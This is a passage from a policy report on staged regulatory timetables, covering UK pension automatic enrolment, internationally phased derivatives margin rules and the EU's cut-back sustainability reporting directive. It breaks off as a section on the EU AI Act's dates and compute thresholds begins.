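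Nearly two-thirds of the employers surveyed had some continuing administrative cost. The most common response, reported by 45 per cent of all the employers, was to accept lower profits or treat the cost as another overhead. Only 6 per cent had given smaller pay rises, 6 per cent had raised prices and 3 per cent had cut or reorganised their workforce. However, Ipsos MORI asked only about administrative costs, and at a time when employers had to contribute just 1 per cent, so the answers are weak evidence of how small firms coped with the later rise to 3 per cent.

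By 2026, business groups were complaining mainly about that kind of recurring cost. The British Chambers of Commerce calculated that the costs government policies impose on small and medium-sized firms had risen by 70 per cent over a decade, and named automatic enrolment as one of the causes, according to Professional Pensions' *Auto-enrolment increases add to soaring SME costs, says Chambers of Commerce* (2026). The figure covers many policies, so it does not measure the cost of pensions, but it does suggest that a late start gives firms only temporary relief from a duty to pay money every month.

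### Whether the Regulator coped with the peak

The National Audit Office examined the programme in November 2015, when the large employers had finished and the great majority of small ones had yet to start. It reported favourably on the first phase. Of the employers due to declare their compliance by 1 September 2015, 99 per cent had done so. Few cases had reached the later stages of enforcement, and the employer complied in 77 per cent of those after the Regulator stepped in. The programme was on budget, with £554 million spent by March 2015 out of an expected £1 billion.

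The auditors were less comfortable about the second phase. In July 2015, the Regulator raised its estimate of the employers still to come from 1.3 million to 1.8 million, because it had changed its assumptions about how many businesses open and close. It relied on a contractor to deal with employers, and the auditors urged it to prepare further measures in case demand was too high. They also wanted it to use the tax authority's live payroll data sooner, so that it could concentrate on employers with eligible staff. As a last resort, the authorities had an "emergency pause" procedure, which CIPP, the professional body for payroll staff, described in its notice *'Emergency pause' in place for automatic enrolment* (2015).

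The rollout finished in February 2018, on the date set in the amended timetable. If anyone used the emergency pause, it cannot have lasted long. Finishing on time is reasonable evidence that the Regulator and the pension schemes handled the volume, but weaker evidence of how well each small employer complied.

The Regulator had to use its powers much more often. The Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that the Regulator would begin by helping employers that had misunderstood the duty, but with 1.6 million employers, even this approach produced many cases. By the end of September 2019, the Regulator had closed 319,720 investigations into possible non-compliance. That is about one for every five employers that had declared their compliance, although it may have investigated some employers more than once. It used its formal powers 128,807 times in the year to March 2019. The Department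 attributes a large increase in formal notices to the move from medium-sized employers to the much more numerous small ones.

In late 2017, 99 per cent of large employers, 97 per cent of medium-sized ones and 84 per cent of small ones said they had enrolled staff. Some of the remaining small employers may have had nobody eligible, so the shortfall may not all be non-compliance. The Regulator found breaches at 74 per cent of the employers it spot-checked between April and June 2019. But it had used data and intelligence to choose whom to check, so the rate among employers generally was presumably much lower.

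This limits the case for staging as a way to help a regulator. The timetable spread out the arrival of small employers, and that seems to have worked. But the Regulator still had to supervise them all afterwards, and the small ones needed more enforcement than the early results suggested.

### Participation since the rollout ended

Between 2012 and 2018, the share of eligible employees in a workplace pension rose from 55 to 87 per cent across the public and private sectors, according to the Department for Work and Pensions. It has since levelled off. In 2025 it was 90 per cent, or 22.6 million people, as reported in Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*.

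Eligible workers at the smallest firms are still less likely to be saving into a workplace pension than those at larger firms. In 2024, about 59 per cent of eligible staff at private employers with fewer than five employees were saving, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025). Pensions Age reports that the figure for 2025 was about 55 per cent. The Office for National Statistics recently changed how it processes the survey behind these figures, which may explain part of the four-point fall, but the gap between the smallest firms and larger ones is much too large to be a statistical effect.

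The timetable probably has little to do with low participation at very small firms. Existing employers of this size had all started by April 2017, so if participation had been low only because they were new to the duty, it should have risen by now. Giving them more time before they started evidently did not solve the problem either.

Opt-outs have also become slightly more common. About 11 to 12 per cent of new savers opted out in the latest year, up from 8 to 10 per cent in the years before. The government thinks the pandemic and the rising cost of living may have made the opt-out rate more volatile.

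The government revived the Pensions Commission in 2025 to consider what should come next. The Second Pensions Commission published its interim report, *Pensions 2050*, in May 2026 and plans to make recommendations in spring 2027. It is more concerned with how little many people save than with getting them into pensions. It estimates that 15 million people are saving too little, and highlights low and middle earners, the self-employed and women, according to the UK government's *Britain is undersaving for retirement, warns Pensions Commission*.

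The Commission emphasises giving employers enough notice. It wants any change to contribution rates or eligibility to be affordable and "easily implemented in an appropriately staged and phased manner", according to a passage quoted in *The adequacy challenge*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. So it still favours gradual change, although it has not yet proposed a timetable or said whether small employers should have longer.

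### Automatic enrolment worked, but did staging?

Cribb and Emmerson's results are strong evidence that automatic enrolment increases pension saving, but not that starting with the largest employers was better than starting with everyone at once. Both of their estimates compare employers that had the duty with employers still waiting for it. To measure the effect of staging, they would have needed a second group of UK employers that all started on the same day, and none existed.

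A single start in 2012 might therefore have produced the same participation several years sooner. Or it might have overwhelmed the Regulator, led large numbers of small firms to ignore the duty, and drawn hostile press coverage that persuaded more workers to opt out. The Regulator and NEST told Johnson and colleagues that a much faster start was not feasible, which makes the second outcome more likely, although nobody tested a faster start.

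Other countries offer only limited evidence on staging by size. Ireland started automatic enrolment for every employer on a single date in January 2026, so it appears to show what happens without staging. Poland brought employers in by size between 2019 and 2021, starting with the largest, so it appears to show whether the British approach works elsewhere.

But the Irish scheme also differs from the UK's in that a public body runs it centrally, so employers do not have to choose a pension scheme. Choosing one is among the hardest tasks for a small British employer, and much of the reason for giving small employers more time. If the Irish launch succeeds, the central body may explain why. The scheme is also less than a year old, so it is too early to judge.

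Poland, like the UK, started with large employers, so comparing the two cannot show what would have happened if all employers had started at once. The pandemic also began partway through the Polish rollout, so large and small employers there started in very different conditions. Wages, state pensions, contribution rates and trust in pension schemes differ between the UK and both comparison countries. Any of these could affect how many workers stay enrolled, and a comparison of only three countries cannot separate their effects from the timetable's.

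### What workers lost by waiting

The cost of the delay is easier to estimate. Most established small employers started automatic enrolment between January 2016 and April 2017, roughly three to four and a half years after the largest. Suppose a worker at one of them waited four years.

A café worker like those in the earlier example, with £13,000 of earnings in the contribution band, would have had contributions of £260 a year at the 2 per cent minimum. Waiting four years therefore cost this worker's pension £1,040. If that money had grown by 3 per cent a year above inflation for 30 years, it would have been worth about £2,500 at retirement in today's prices.

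The worker's real loss was smaller than that, because part of the contribution would have come out of their own wages. Of the 2 per cent, the employer paid 1 per cent, tax relief provided 0.2 per cent and the worker paid 0.8 per cent, which they could spend or save during the wait. The real loss was therefore 1.2 per cent of £13,000, or £156 a year.

The minimum may be too low a figure to use in the calculation, because some employers and workers contributed more. Cribb and Emmerson found that automatic enrolment added an average of £45 a month to the contributions of eligible workers at small employers, including those who opted out or already had a pension.

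| Basis of the estimate | Per year | Over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's minimum contribution and tax relief only | £156 | £624 |
| Total minimum contribution | £260 | £1,040 |
| Average increase found by Cribb and Emmerson | £540 | £2,160 |

The last figure is the least certain because it is based on the sample of 291 people. That uncertainty means it could be anywhere from about £1,300 to £3,100.

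The government expected 3.4 million people at small employers to stay in a pension. If each of them missed £1,040, together they missed about £3.5 billion.

This is the loss compared with all employers starting in October 2012. A more realistic alternative, reaching small employers two years sooner, would have avoided about half of it. The ministers' 2011 delay alone accounted for about a year of the loss.

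Individual losses were modest because contributions were so low during the rollout. At the 8 per cent rate that has applied since 2019, the same worker would lose £4,160 by waiting four years. But the low rate was partly a result of the staging, because ministers held back the rises until the last employers had started. In the government's analysis of the 2011 delay, postponing the higher rate cost people far more than the later staging dates did. A long timetable therefore probably cost workers more by delaying the rises for those already enrolled than by enrolling others late.

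### What the extra years were used for

Whether those losses were worth accepting depends partly on how the authorities and the pension industry used the time. They succeeded most clearly in supplying schemes for employers to use. By November 2019, NEST had 770,000 employers, slightly more than the government had forecast in 2012. It also had over 8.6 million members, more than twice the forecast, although the member count presumably includes people who had since changed jobs. Among the small employers that Ipsos MORI surveyed, 58 per cent of those setting up a new scheme had chosen NEST, and most of the rest had found a private provider.

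Staging was not the only reason small employers could find a scheme, because NEST had to accept every employer. Without such a provider, small employers might still have failed to find a scheme, only in 2016 instead of 2012. But staging did help, because it let NEST grow gradually from no members to several million before most small employers joined.

The authorities also learned from the early employers. The National Audit Office found that the Regulator and NEST had used their experience with large employers to build websites and online tools for small ones, so that fewer people would need to phone a call centre. The government lowered its forecast for opt-outs from 28 to 15 per cent and raised the number of people it expected to save more from seven million to nine million.

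The government learned less about how very small firms behaved. The few months between the test group and the main wave were enough to fix a confusing letter or a faulty web page, but not to find out how many workers would still be in a pension a year later. Cribb and Emmerson's data on the test group come from April 2016, when the main wave had already begun, and they published their results in 2021. To get evidence of that quality first, the government would have had to leave at least a year between the test and the main wave, which would have further disadvantaged the workers who were waiting.

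The extra time probably made the duty easier for small employers to carry out. Most of those interviewed in 2016 and 2018 said it had taken less time and money than they had feared, according to the Department for Work and Pensions. By then, many accountants had already dealt with the duty for other clients, and the online tools existed. An employer starting in 2012 would have had neither advantage. The delay also saved small firms several years of contributions, but their staff missed out on that money.

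## Margin rules for derivatives: a staged start agreed between countries

Automatic enrolment applied in one country, to employers that competed mostly with each other. The banks that dominate derivatives trading compete worldwide, so a bank facing a costly rule in New York can lose business to one in Frankfurt or Singapore. Even so, regulators from about two dozen countries committed to a common rule for these firms, and most of the large financial centres phased it in by firm size between 2016 and 2022.

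### What margin is and why regulators required it

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a currency. In an interest rate swap, for example, one party might pay the other a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum for ten years and receive a variable rate in return. The agreed sum, called the notional amount, never changes hands, so the money at risk is usually a small fraction of it.

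One party to a derivative may fail while it owes the other money. For standard contracts, a clearing house can stand between the two and pay if either defaults. Many contracts are too unusual for this, so the parties deal with each other directly. Margin is the collateral, mostly cash and government bonds, that they hand over to cover the loss if one of them fails.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that firms had used derivatives to take large risks that regulators could not see, and that one default could pass losses on to many other firms. In 2011, the G20 group of large economies asked two international bodies to write common margin rules: the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which does the same for securities markets. They published a standard in 2013, and its current text is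 *Margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2020).

The rules require two kinds of margin. Variation margin settles the gains and losses so far, usually every day. If a swap moves €5 million in one bank's favour, the other bank hands over €5 million. Initial margin covers the further loss that could build up after one party defaults and before the other replaces the contract. It must cover all but the worst 1 per cent of price movements over ten days, judged on data that include a financial crisis.

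Suppose two large banks have a single contract with each other, a ten-year interest rate swap with a notional amount of €2 billion. Under the standard's simplest method, initial margin is 4 per cent of that, or €80 million. The banks may leave the first €50 million uncollected, so each must post at least €30 million to the other, usually with a third party. The banks cannot offset these amounts, because each needs protection if the other fails.

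Before the rule, large dealers often demanded initial margin from customers but rarely gave any. A 2012 survey found that they held about €95 billion of it and had handed over about €6 billion, according to the Basel Committee and IOSCO's *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025). Regulators wanted the firm that defaulted to bear more of the loss. They also wanted to make uncleared contracts more expensive, so that firms would send more trades through clearing houses.

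### The size measure and the six phases

The standard sorts firms by the notional amount of their uncleared derivatives, totalled across the whole corporate group and averaged over the ends of March, April and May. Counting the whole group prevents a bank from getting below a threshold by spreading its contracts among subsidiaries. A group above the threshold had to start exchanging initial margin that September, but only on new contracts and only with other groups above it.

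| Phase | Start of initial margin | Group's average notional amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2016 | More than €3 trillion |
| 2 | September 2017 | More than €2.25 trillion |
| 3 | September 2018 | More than €1.5 trillion |
| 4 | September 2019 | More than €0.75 trillion |
| 5 | September 2021 | More than €50 billion |
| 6 | September 2022 | More than €8 billion |

Variation margin had a much shorter timetable. Groups above €3 trillion were to start in September 2016 and all other financial firms in March 2017.

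The rule permanently exempts groups below €8 billion from initial margin, so it combines an exemption with a staged start. Most of these groups would probably never have owed more than the €50 million that firms may leave uncollected. A single payroll count set the pension staging dates, but the derivatives count happens every year, so a group that shrinks below €8 billion can become exempt.

Notional amount is convenient because every contract states it, but it is only a rough guide to risk. The total includes ordinary currency forwards and swaps, even though these are exempt from initial margin. A fund with €10 billion of them and no other derivatives would exceed the final threshold but owe no initial margin.

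### Why the last phases came late

The original plan had only five phases, and the last would have lowered the threshold from €750 billion to €8 billion in one step. *Initial Margin Phase 5* (Haynes, Lau and Tuckman, 2018) used trade data reported in the United States to estimate what this would involve. The three were economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps.

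| Phases as planned in 2018 | Groups | Average notional amount per group | Share of total notional amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 23 | $12.7 trillion | 83% |
| 4 | 20 | $1 trillion | 6% |
| 5 | 704 | $54 billion | 11% |

The first four phases therefore dealt with 43 groups, and the fifth would have brought in 16 times as many on a single day. Those 704 groups had nearly 7,000 trading relationships with swap dealers, and each relationship could need a new collateral agreement. Even the first phase had been a lot of work. It covered only about 20 firms in the United States, Japan and Canada, but ISDA's *Margin Rules Lessons Learned* (2016) reports that they had to negotiate or revise hundreds of documents, and possibly thousands. (ISDA is the trade association for the derivatives industry.)

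Industry associations asked for more time, for a permanent threshold of $50 billion or $100 billion, and for regulators to stop counting the exempt currency contracts. That last change would have removed 203 of the 704 groups. In July 2019, the Basel Committee and IOSCO granted only the extra time. They kept September 2020 as the date for groups above €50 billion and gave the rest until September 2021. When the pandemic began, they delayed both dates by a year.

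A permanent threshold of $50 billion would have been easy to defend. Haynes and colleagues estimate that it would have exempted 542 of the 704 groups while removing only about 3 per cent of the total notional amount from the rule. Regulators chose to include the smaller groups later instead of exempting them permanently, as the UK government did with its smallest employers, although the regulators gave up much less coverage by waiting.

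Splitting the last phase spread the work. In a 2024 survey, banks reported 2,178 trading relationships with firms from the first four phases, 2,040 with firms from phase 5 and 2,780 with firms from phase 6. Without the split, about 69 per cent of these relationships would have come under the rules at the same time.

The industry also built shared tools for complying. ISDA developed a standard model for initial margin, which firms now use to calculate at least 90 per cent of the amounts they exchange. Other companies offer custody, document drafting and help resolving disputes, so a small fund does not have to set all of this up itself.

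### The uneven start of 2016

The regulators had already postponed the whole timetable for every country in 2015, moving the first start date back nine months to 1 September 2016. But in June 2016, the European Commission said it would not finish its own rules until the end of the year, and that the largest EU firms would start some time before the middle of 2017.

American firms immediately asked for a delay too. At a congressional hearing on 14 June, an executive of the exchange operator CME said the EU's decision put US banks at a "huge disadvantage", as Risk.net reported in *Delay US non-cleared margin rules, industry tells Congress*. Regulators in Washington and Tokyo refused to delay their rules. They criticised the Commission, which then proposed to follow the international timetable as closely as it could, according to Gulf Times' *EU plays catch up on swaps collateral under US pressure*.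 But in August, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore also announced delays.

Of 24 jurisdictions, only the United States, Japan and Canada were left to start on time. Giancarlo (2016), a CFTC commissioner, thought the United States should have waited. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding the Implementation Date*, he predicted that foreign banks would take business, probably worth tens of billions of dollars, from American ones. He expected those banks to use their new revenue as a reason to lobby for further delays, and thought the United States would have lost its leverage over the other governments.

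On the day itself, the CFTC gave dealers some relief until 3 October. Several news reports described this as a one-month delay, but *Have Uncleared Margin Rules Impacted Swap Activity?*, an analysis by the derivatives data firm Clarus, points out that the relief was narrower. The largest dealers still had to exchange margin, but they had more time to arrange for a third party to hold it.

The other large financial centres followed fairly quickly. In the EU, the variation margin rules began to apply to trades between the largest firms on 4 February 2017, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore started in March, Switzerland in August and South Korea in September, so Giancarlo's fear of repeated postponement proved wrong for the most important markets. Some smaller markets took much longer. Initial margin rules began in Mexico in January 2025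 and in India that April, and Argentina still had none at the end of 2025.

### Whether trading moved

For about five months, the largest American and Japanese banks had to exchange margin under their own countries' rules while their European rivals did not. If a staged start drives business abroad, some sign of it should have appeared then.

In one report, *U.S. gives swap dealers more time on margin rules, Asia trading stumbles*, Kitano, Price and Polansek (2016) wrote that Asian trading had come close to a halt. A consultant in Hong Kong told them that banks from Europe, Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia had stopped trading uncleared derivatives with American and Japanese banks to avoid having to post collateral. Traders said some banks had stopped because their systems and paperwork were not ready, a different problem that would have eased within weeks.

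Traders elsewhere were calmer. *Margin D-day, US repo and CTAs go OTC* (2016), Risk.net's account of the same day, quotes a manager at a European bank who was surprised by how few problems arose, although a trader in Tokyo said volumes were very light. Clarus checked US trade reports for a fall in trading and found no clear one in ordinary interest rate swaps, options on swaps or several currency contracts. Swaps between two currencies may have dipped slightly. But the analysis covered only three trading days around a public holiday, and US data would not show trades that two foreign banks had made with each other instead.

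The European start adds a little evidence. Trading stayed at normal levels around 4 February 2017, when only the largest firms were affected. It rose sharply just before 1 March, the start date for everyone else, and the FCA heard that firms had brought trades forward. Since the rule applied only to new contracts, a firm could avoid it for a while by signing early.

The clearest shift was towards clearing houses. Non-deliverable forwards are contracts, settled with a single payment of the profit, on the future exchange rate of currencies such as the Korean won. McCauley and Shu (2016), in *Non-deliverable forwards*, found that clearing of these contracts took off in September 2016, when the American, Japanese and Canadian banks started to post margin. Clarus' *BIS 2016 FX Data* puts the cleared share at 2 per cent in April of that year and 10 per cent some months after the rules began. Onur,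 Reiffen and Sharma, in *The effect of the last two phases of the uncleared margin rule*, found that when the smaller firms joined in 2021 and 2022, total trading of these contracts changed little, but the newly covered traders cleared much more.

So nobody seems to have documented a large move of business abroad, and firms avoided the rule mainly in a way that regulators had wanted to encourage. This is only moderately reassuring, because the gap between the main centres was short, everyone expected it to close, and European banks had been preparing for the September date anyway. A gap of five years with no agreed end might have had a very different effect.

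The rule increased collateral. The initial margin held by surveyed banks rose from 0.03 per cent of notional amount in 2012 to 0.16 per cent in 2024, although regulators had forecast 0.5 per cent. The two samples differ, but the increase is not in doubt. The Basel Committee and IOSCO found no serious problems in their 2025 review, although they were assessing their own standard.

### Trades that fall under two countries' rules

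A cross-border trade can fall under two sets of margin rules. Suppose a Canadian bank's subsidiary in Tokyo trades with a Japanese bank. Japan's rules apply because the subsidiary is a Japanese company, and Canada's may apply because its parent is Canadian. If the two countries accept different collateral or calculate the amount differently, the subsidiary has to meet each set of rules separately, or may be unable to meet both.

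Substituted compliance solves this by letting a firm follow one country's rules in place of another's. In this example, the Canadian supervisor could allow the subsidiary to follow only the Japanese rules if it considered them consistent with the international standard. Some countries write this permission into their rules, and others grant it when firms apply. Without the consistency condition, a bank could move its trades to a subsidiary in the most lenient country and ask its home supervisor to accept whatever rules applied there.

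Substituted compliance depends on both countries having rules in force. Regulators could not use it with the EU in September 2016 because the EU had no final rules to recognise. It also depends on the rules staying similar, which can be difficult even within one country. In July 2026, the CFTC relaxed parts of its margin rules, including the list of collateral it accepts, but the US bank regulators have not done the same. Simpson Thacher's *CFTC Finalizes Amendments to Uncleared Swap Margin Rules* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that firms registered with more than one regulator may have to follow two different sets of rules.

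### What made coordination possible, and what AI lacks

The Basel Committee and IOSCO could not force any government to act, as the events of 2016 showed. But their permanent working group collected data, heard the industry's complaints and changed the timetable for everyone in 2015, 2019 and 2020. When the last phase proved too large, countries could negotiate a change to a common schedule. No international body of regulators sets minimum duties and start dates for frontier AI developers, so a government that wants to delay has no common timetable to depart from.

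Countries that followed the standard also used the same basic measure of size, sorting groups by their average notional amount, with broadly similar thresholds. Some details varied (the US rules, for example, set the thresholds in dollars and took some of the averages over different months), but a bank could tell roughly when the rules would start to apply to it in each country. AI regulation already has a partly shared measure, because several laws and bills use training compute, but they do not all set the same threshold.

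The most important difference is that a derivative has two parties. An American bank under the rule had to collect margin from any European bank above €3 trillion, whether or not the EU had started. The European bank could comply or stop trading with it. Stopping was costly, because most banks have their biggest positions with the largest dealers. Each country that started on time therefore extended the rule to some firms in countries that had not, which probably gave those countries less reason to delay.

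Unlike banks that trade derivatives with each other, AI developers can train and sell models without signing contracts with their rivals, so a safety duty on an American developer does not extend to a foreign competitor through their ordinary business. If a country imposed AI duties early, its developers would bear the cost, as American banks did in 2016, but would not pass any of the duty on to their competitors.

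## EU sustainability reporting: a staged start whose later stages were cut back

The pensions and margin timetables were both delayed, but every stage eventually took effect in the UK and the main financial centres. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive also phased in its duties by company size, and the first group had to report in 2025. Lawmakers then postponed the later stages and, in February 2026, cancelled most of them. About 85 per cent of the companies originally covered will no longer have to report.

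### What companies had to report, and when

The EU adopted the directive in December 2022. It required companies to report how they affect people and the environment, and how social and environmental problems affect them. A brewery, for example, might report how much water it takes from a river and what a drought would cost it. Standards list the individual facts to disclose, called datapoints, and an outside auditor has to check the report.

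The directive covered all large companies and all listed companies except the smallest. According to the law firm Eubelius, a company counted as large if it met two of three tests: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees. An unlisted furniture maker with 260 staff and €55 million in turnover would have been covered.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that about 45,000 companies would have had to publish reports. The number could have been anywhere from 31,000 to 77,000, because a subsidiary can usually rely on its parent's report and nobody knew how many would. For its estimate, the Commission assumed that 30 per cent of subsidiaries would report separately.

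The table shows the first financial year that each group had to report on. The reports themselves come out a year later.

| Group | Original timetable | After April 2025 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 staff | 2024 | 2024 | 2024, but those below the new thresholds leave from 2027 |
| Other large companies | 2025 | 2027 | 2027, but only those above the new thresholds |
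| Listed small and medium-sized companies | 2026, with an option to wait two more years | 2028 | Never |

### How the EU withdrew the later stages

The argument for cutting back was about competitiveness. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called the reporting rules "a major source of regulatory burden" and wanted the EU to pay more attention to company size. The Commission then set a target of cutting administrative burdens by 25 per cent for all companies and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones.

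On 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed two laws, one to postpone the later stages and one to shrink the directive. The postponement was simple enough to pass quickly, and Parliament and the member states had agreed to it by 14 April, 47 days later. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025), known as the "stop-the-clock" directive, was meant to spare companies "unnecessary and avoidable costs" while the EU simplified the rules. The Commission told Parliament that the delay kept smaller listed companies from having to start reporting while lawmakers considered exempting them permanently.

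The second law took a year. The Commission wanted to require reports only from large companies with more than 1,000 employees, which would have left about 10,000 companies covered. Hodgson (2025) reported in *Commission delivers first phase of ‘simplification’ drive* that the Commission insisted this was not deregulation. According to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, the member states settled their position in June and Parliament in November. In December they reached a deal that cut further than the Commission had proposed.

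The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) requires a company to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. The Commission had estimated that about 3,000 companies meet the employee threshold but not the turnover threshold. That leaves roughly 7,000 of the original 45,000 companies having to report.

The other 38,000 or so companies now have an exemption with no end date instead of a staged start. The Commission must report by April 2031 on whether to widen the scope again, but the scope won't widen automatically if the Commission doesn't recommend it.

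The new law took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to put it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. Shorter reporting standards, with over 60 per cent fewer mandatory disclosures, came into force on 10 November 2026 and apply from the 2027 financial year, as XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* explains. The Commission is still consulting on how auditors should check the reports, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). So far, only the first group has had to publish reports, and the companies remaining in the second group will follow in 2028.

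The same law also narrowed a related directive, which requires companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. That directive had three stages as well. Lawmakers delayed the first to July 2029 and cancelled the other two. The directive now covers only companies that meet the first stage's thresholds of more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover.

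### Why later stages are easy to cancel

A company still waiting for its start date gains more from cancellation than one that has already started. The Commission estimated that the average large unlisted company would spend about €47,000 setting up its reporting and audit, and then €90,000 a year. Cancellation saves a company in the first group only the annual cost, because it has already paid for the setup, but it saves a company in a later group both. Companies in later groups therefore have a good reason to ask for a delay, and then to use the delay to ask for an exemption.

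Some businesses asked the Commission for the exact thresholds that later became law, but it is less clear that the companies still waiting to start reporting led the lobbying. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) examines a closed meeting that the Commission held in February 2025 instead of a public consultation. Of the 110 organisations there, at least two-thirds represented business and only 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations. Small and medium-sized firms and their representatives accounted for less than 4 per cent of the published meetings held by the responsible commissioner, his staff and Parliament's lead negotiator.

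Kergueno and colleagues' meeting counts suggest that very large companies, including some that probably still have to report, did much of the lobbying. National business federations, which also represent mid-sized firms, took part too. The counts cannot show who changed a lawmaker's mind, and Kergueno and colleagues work for Transparency International EU, which campaigns against corruption.

Companies that have already started complying may defend the timetable because they want their rivals to face the same costs. The British employment agencies made a similar argument when they asked for a common pension date. In the EU, some companies opposed reopening the supply-chain directive because they had already invested in preparing for it. But large companies could also seek relief for themselves, and they got shorter standards and a promise that audits would not become stricter.

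The first group bore the cost alone until that relief arrived. The April 2025 postponement did not cover this group, so the Commission had to make a separate "quick fix", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts “quick fix” for companies already conducting corporate sustainability reporting*. The fix gave the group's larger companies some of the allowances that had applied only to those with up to 750 employees.

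Companies with between 500 and 1,000 staff fared worst. For example, a listed manufacturer with 600 employees that set up its reporting in 2024 has to report on that year, and on 2025 and 2026 as well unless its government excuses it. Its duty then ends. At the Commission's average costs, it could spend about €317,000 on a duty that lasts three years, while an unlisted rival of the same size never has to report.

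Companies in the second group that had prepared on time could also lose money. They were due to report on 2025, and the Commission proposed the delay almost two months into that year. Sustainability Online's *5 key takeaways from the EU Omnibus Proposal* quotes Aleksandra Palinska of Eurosif, which represents sustainable investors, as saying that reopening the rules "harms the first movers".

The Commission expected its proposal to save exempted companies €1.6 billion in set-up costs, which assumes that none of them had yet spent the money. For a related reporting duty, it assumed that half had. If half had here too, companies had already spent roughly €800 million preparing for a duty that most of them would never have. Some of that work may still be useful, because banks and customers often ask for the same information.

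These cuts may lead companies to put off preparing for the next staged law. Suppose a company would pay 30 per cent more to prepare in a hurry than to prepare early. It would then expect to save money by waiting if it thought lawmakers were more than 23 per cent likely to cancel its stage. If many companies wait, many will be unready when the date approaches, and lawmakers will find it harder to refuse a delay.

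### The case for stopping

Another advantage of staging is that lawmakers can stop partway through. If all 45,000 companies had started in 2025, nearly all would have paid the set-up costs before lawmakers changed their minds.

There was also a decent argument that the directive covered too many companies. The furniture maker with €55 million in sales would have spent about 0.16 per cent of its sales on reporting each year. The Commission assumed that the larger companies still covered would spend an average of €185,000 a year, which is 0.009 per cent of sales for a group with sales of €2 billion. Relative to sales, the smaller firm would have spent about 18 times as much. Insurers complained that in one member state the definition of a large company covered 99.7 per cent of insurers, including small regional firms.

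*Commission welcomes political agreement on Omnibus I simplification package* (European Commission, 2025) argues that the largest companies are likely to have the biggest effect on the climate and the environment, so the EU can exempt the others without giving up the directive's aims. This is plausible for emissions, but the Commission did not estimate how much useful information would disappear. Investors said they would lose comparable data on thousands of companies. Reporting costs are much easier to put in euros than the benefits, so it is hard to say whether the original scope was excessive or the new one is too narrow.

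The first group provided a useful trial of the standards. EFRAG, which drafts them for the Commission, studied the reports for 2024 and the questions companies had sent in, then cut the mandatory datapoints by 61 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026).

The decision about which companies to cover had much less evidence behind it. The Commission proposed the new scope in February 2025, when the first reports were only beginning to appear. Some of the businesses and groups it consulted had wanted any review of the standards to wait for lessons from those reports. Eight civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had acted without a public consultation or an impact assessment. The Ombudsman found maladministration in November 2025, as Kergueno and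 colleagues report. Lawmakers may have been right to narrow the scope, but they did not use the staged start to test whether the original scope was a mistake.

### Why the UK kept its small employers

British ministers faced similar pressure in 2011, and they delayed small employers without exempting them. One possible explanation is that the UK had legislated early for every stage. But so had the EU, and its timetable was harder to change on paper. British ministers could amend the staging dates by regulation, while the EU dates were in the directive itself, so changing them took a vote in Parliament and the agreement of the member states. That took less than seven weeks. (The EU has since changed dates in its AI Act too.)

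Agreement between political parties is a better but incomplete explanation. A Labour government passed the Pensions Act 2008, and the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats kept the duty when they took office in 2010. But the European Parliament had also passed the reporting directive by a large majority, and Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when the EU adopted it and when it was cut back. So broad support at the start doesn't guarantee that a timetable will survive. It may have helped that the new British government waited for Johnson and colleagues' review before deciding whether to exempt anyone.

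The pension duty was also domestic, so ministers heard little about foreign rivals, whereas the EU's critics complained that companies elsewhere did not face the same costs. This probably made the political argument for cutting back much stronger, but it does not explain which companies the EU exempted. The biggest companies are presumably the most exposed to world markets, and they still have to report, as do foreign groups with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU. The margin rules also applied to firms that compete across borders, and regulators completed those stages, although an international agreement committed them to it.

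The most convincing difference is who benefits. A British firm with 260 eligible staff, each with £13,000 of earnings in the contribution band, must pay about £101,000 a year into their pensions at the current rate. That is at least as much as the EU furniture maker would have spent on reporting. But the pension money goes to 260 identifiable people, and unions and pension funds could easily explain to a minister what workers would lose from an exemption. Few people will notice if the furniture maker publishes no sustainability report, although investors and campaigners will have less information.

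The cuts went ahead despite some organised support for the rules. Auditors stood to lose about €2 billion a year in fees from the Commission's proposal, and investors, unions and campaign groups objected to reopening the rules. We cannot tell from two cases how much each difference between them mattered, but a later stage is probably safer from cuts when the people it would protect know they are due to benefit.

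## The EU AI Act's dates and compute thresholds for general-purpose models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets its start dates by type of duty, rather than giving smaller companies a later start as the pensions, margin and sustainability timetables do. The bans on certain uses of AI began first, and the rules for high-risk products come last. For developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the Act also sets heavier duties above a compute threshold. Two developers that release similar models on the same day owe the same duties from that day, even if one has 30 staff and the other has 100,000.

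The EU postponed part of this timetable in July 2026, five months after it cut back sustainability reporting, but it did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

### The two thresholds and the duties at each

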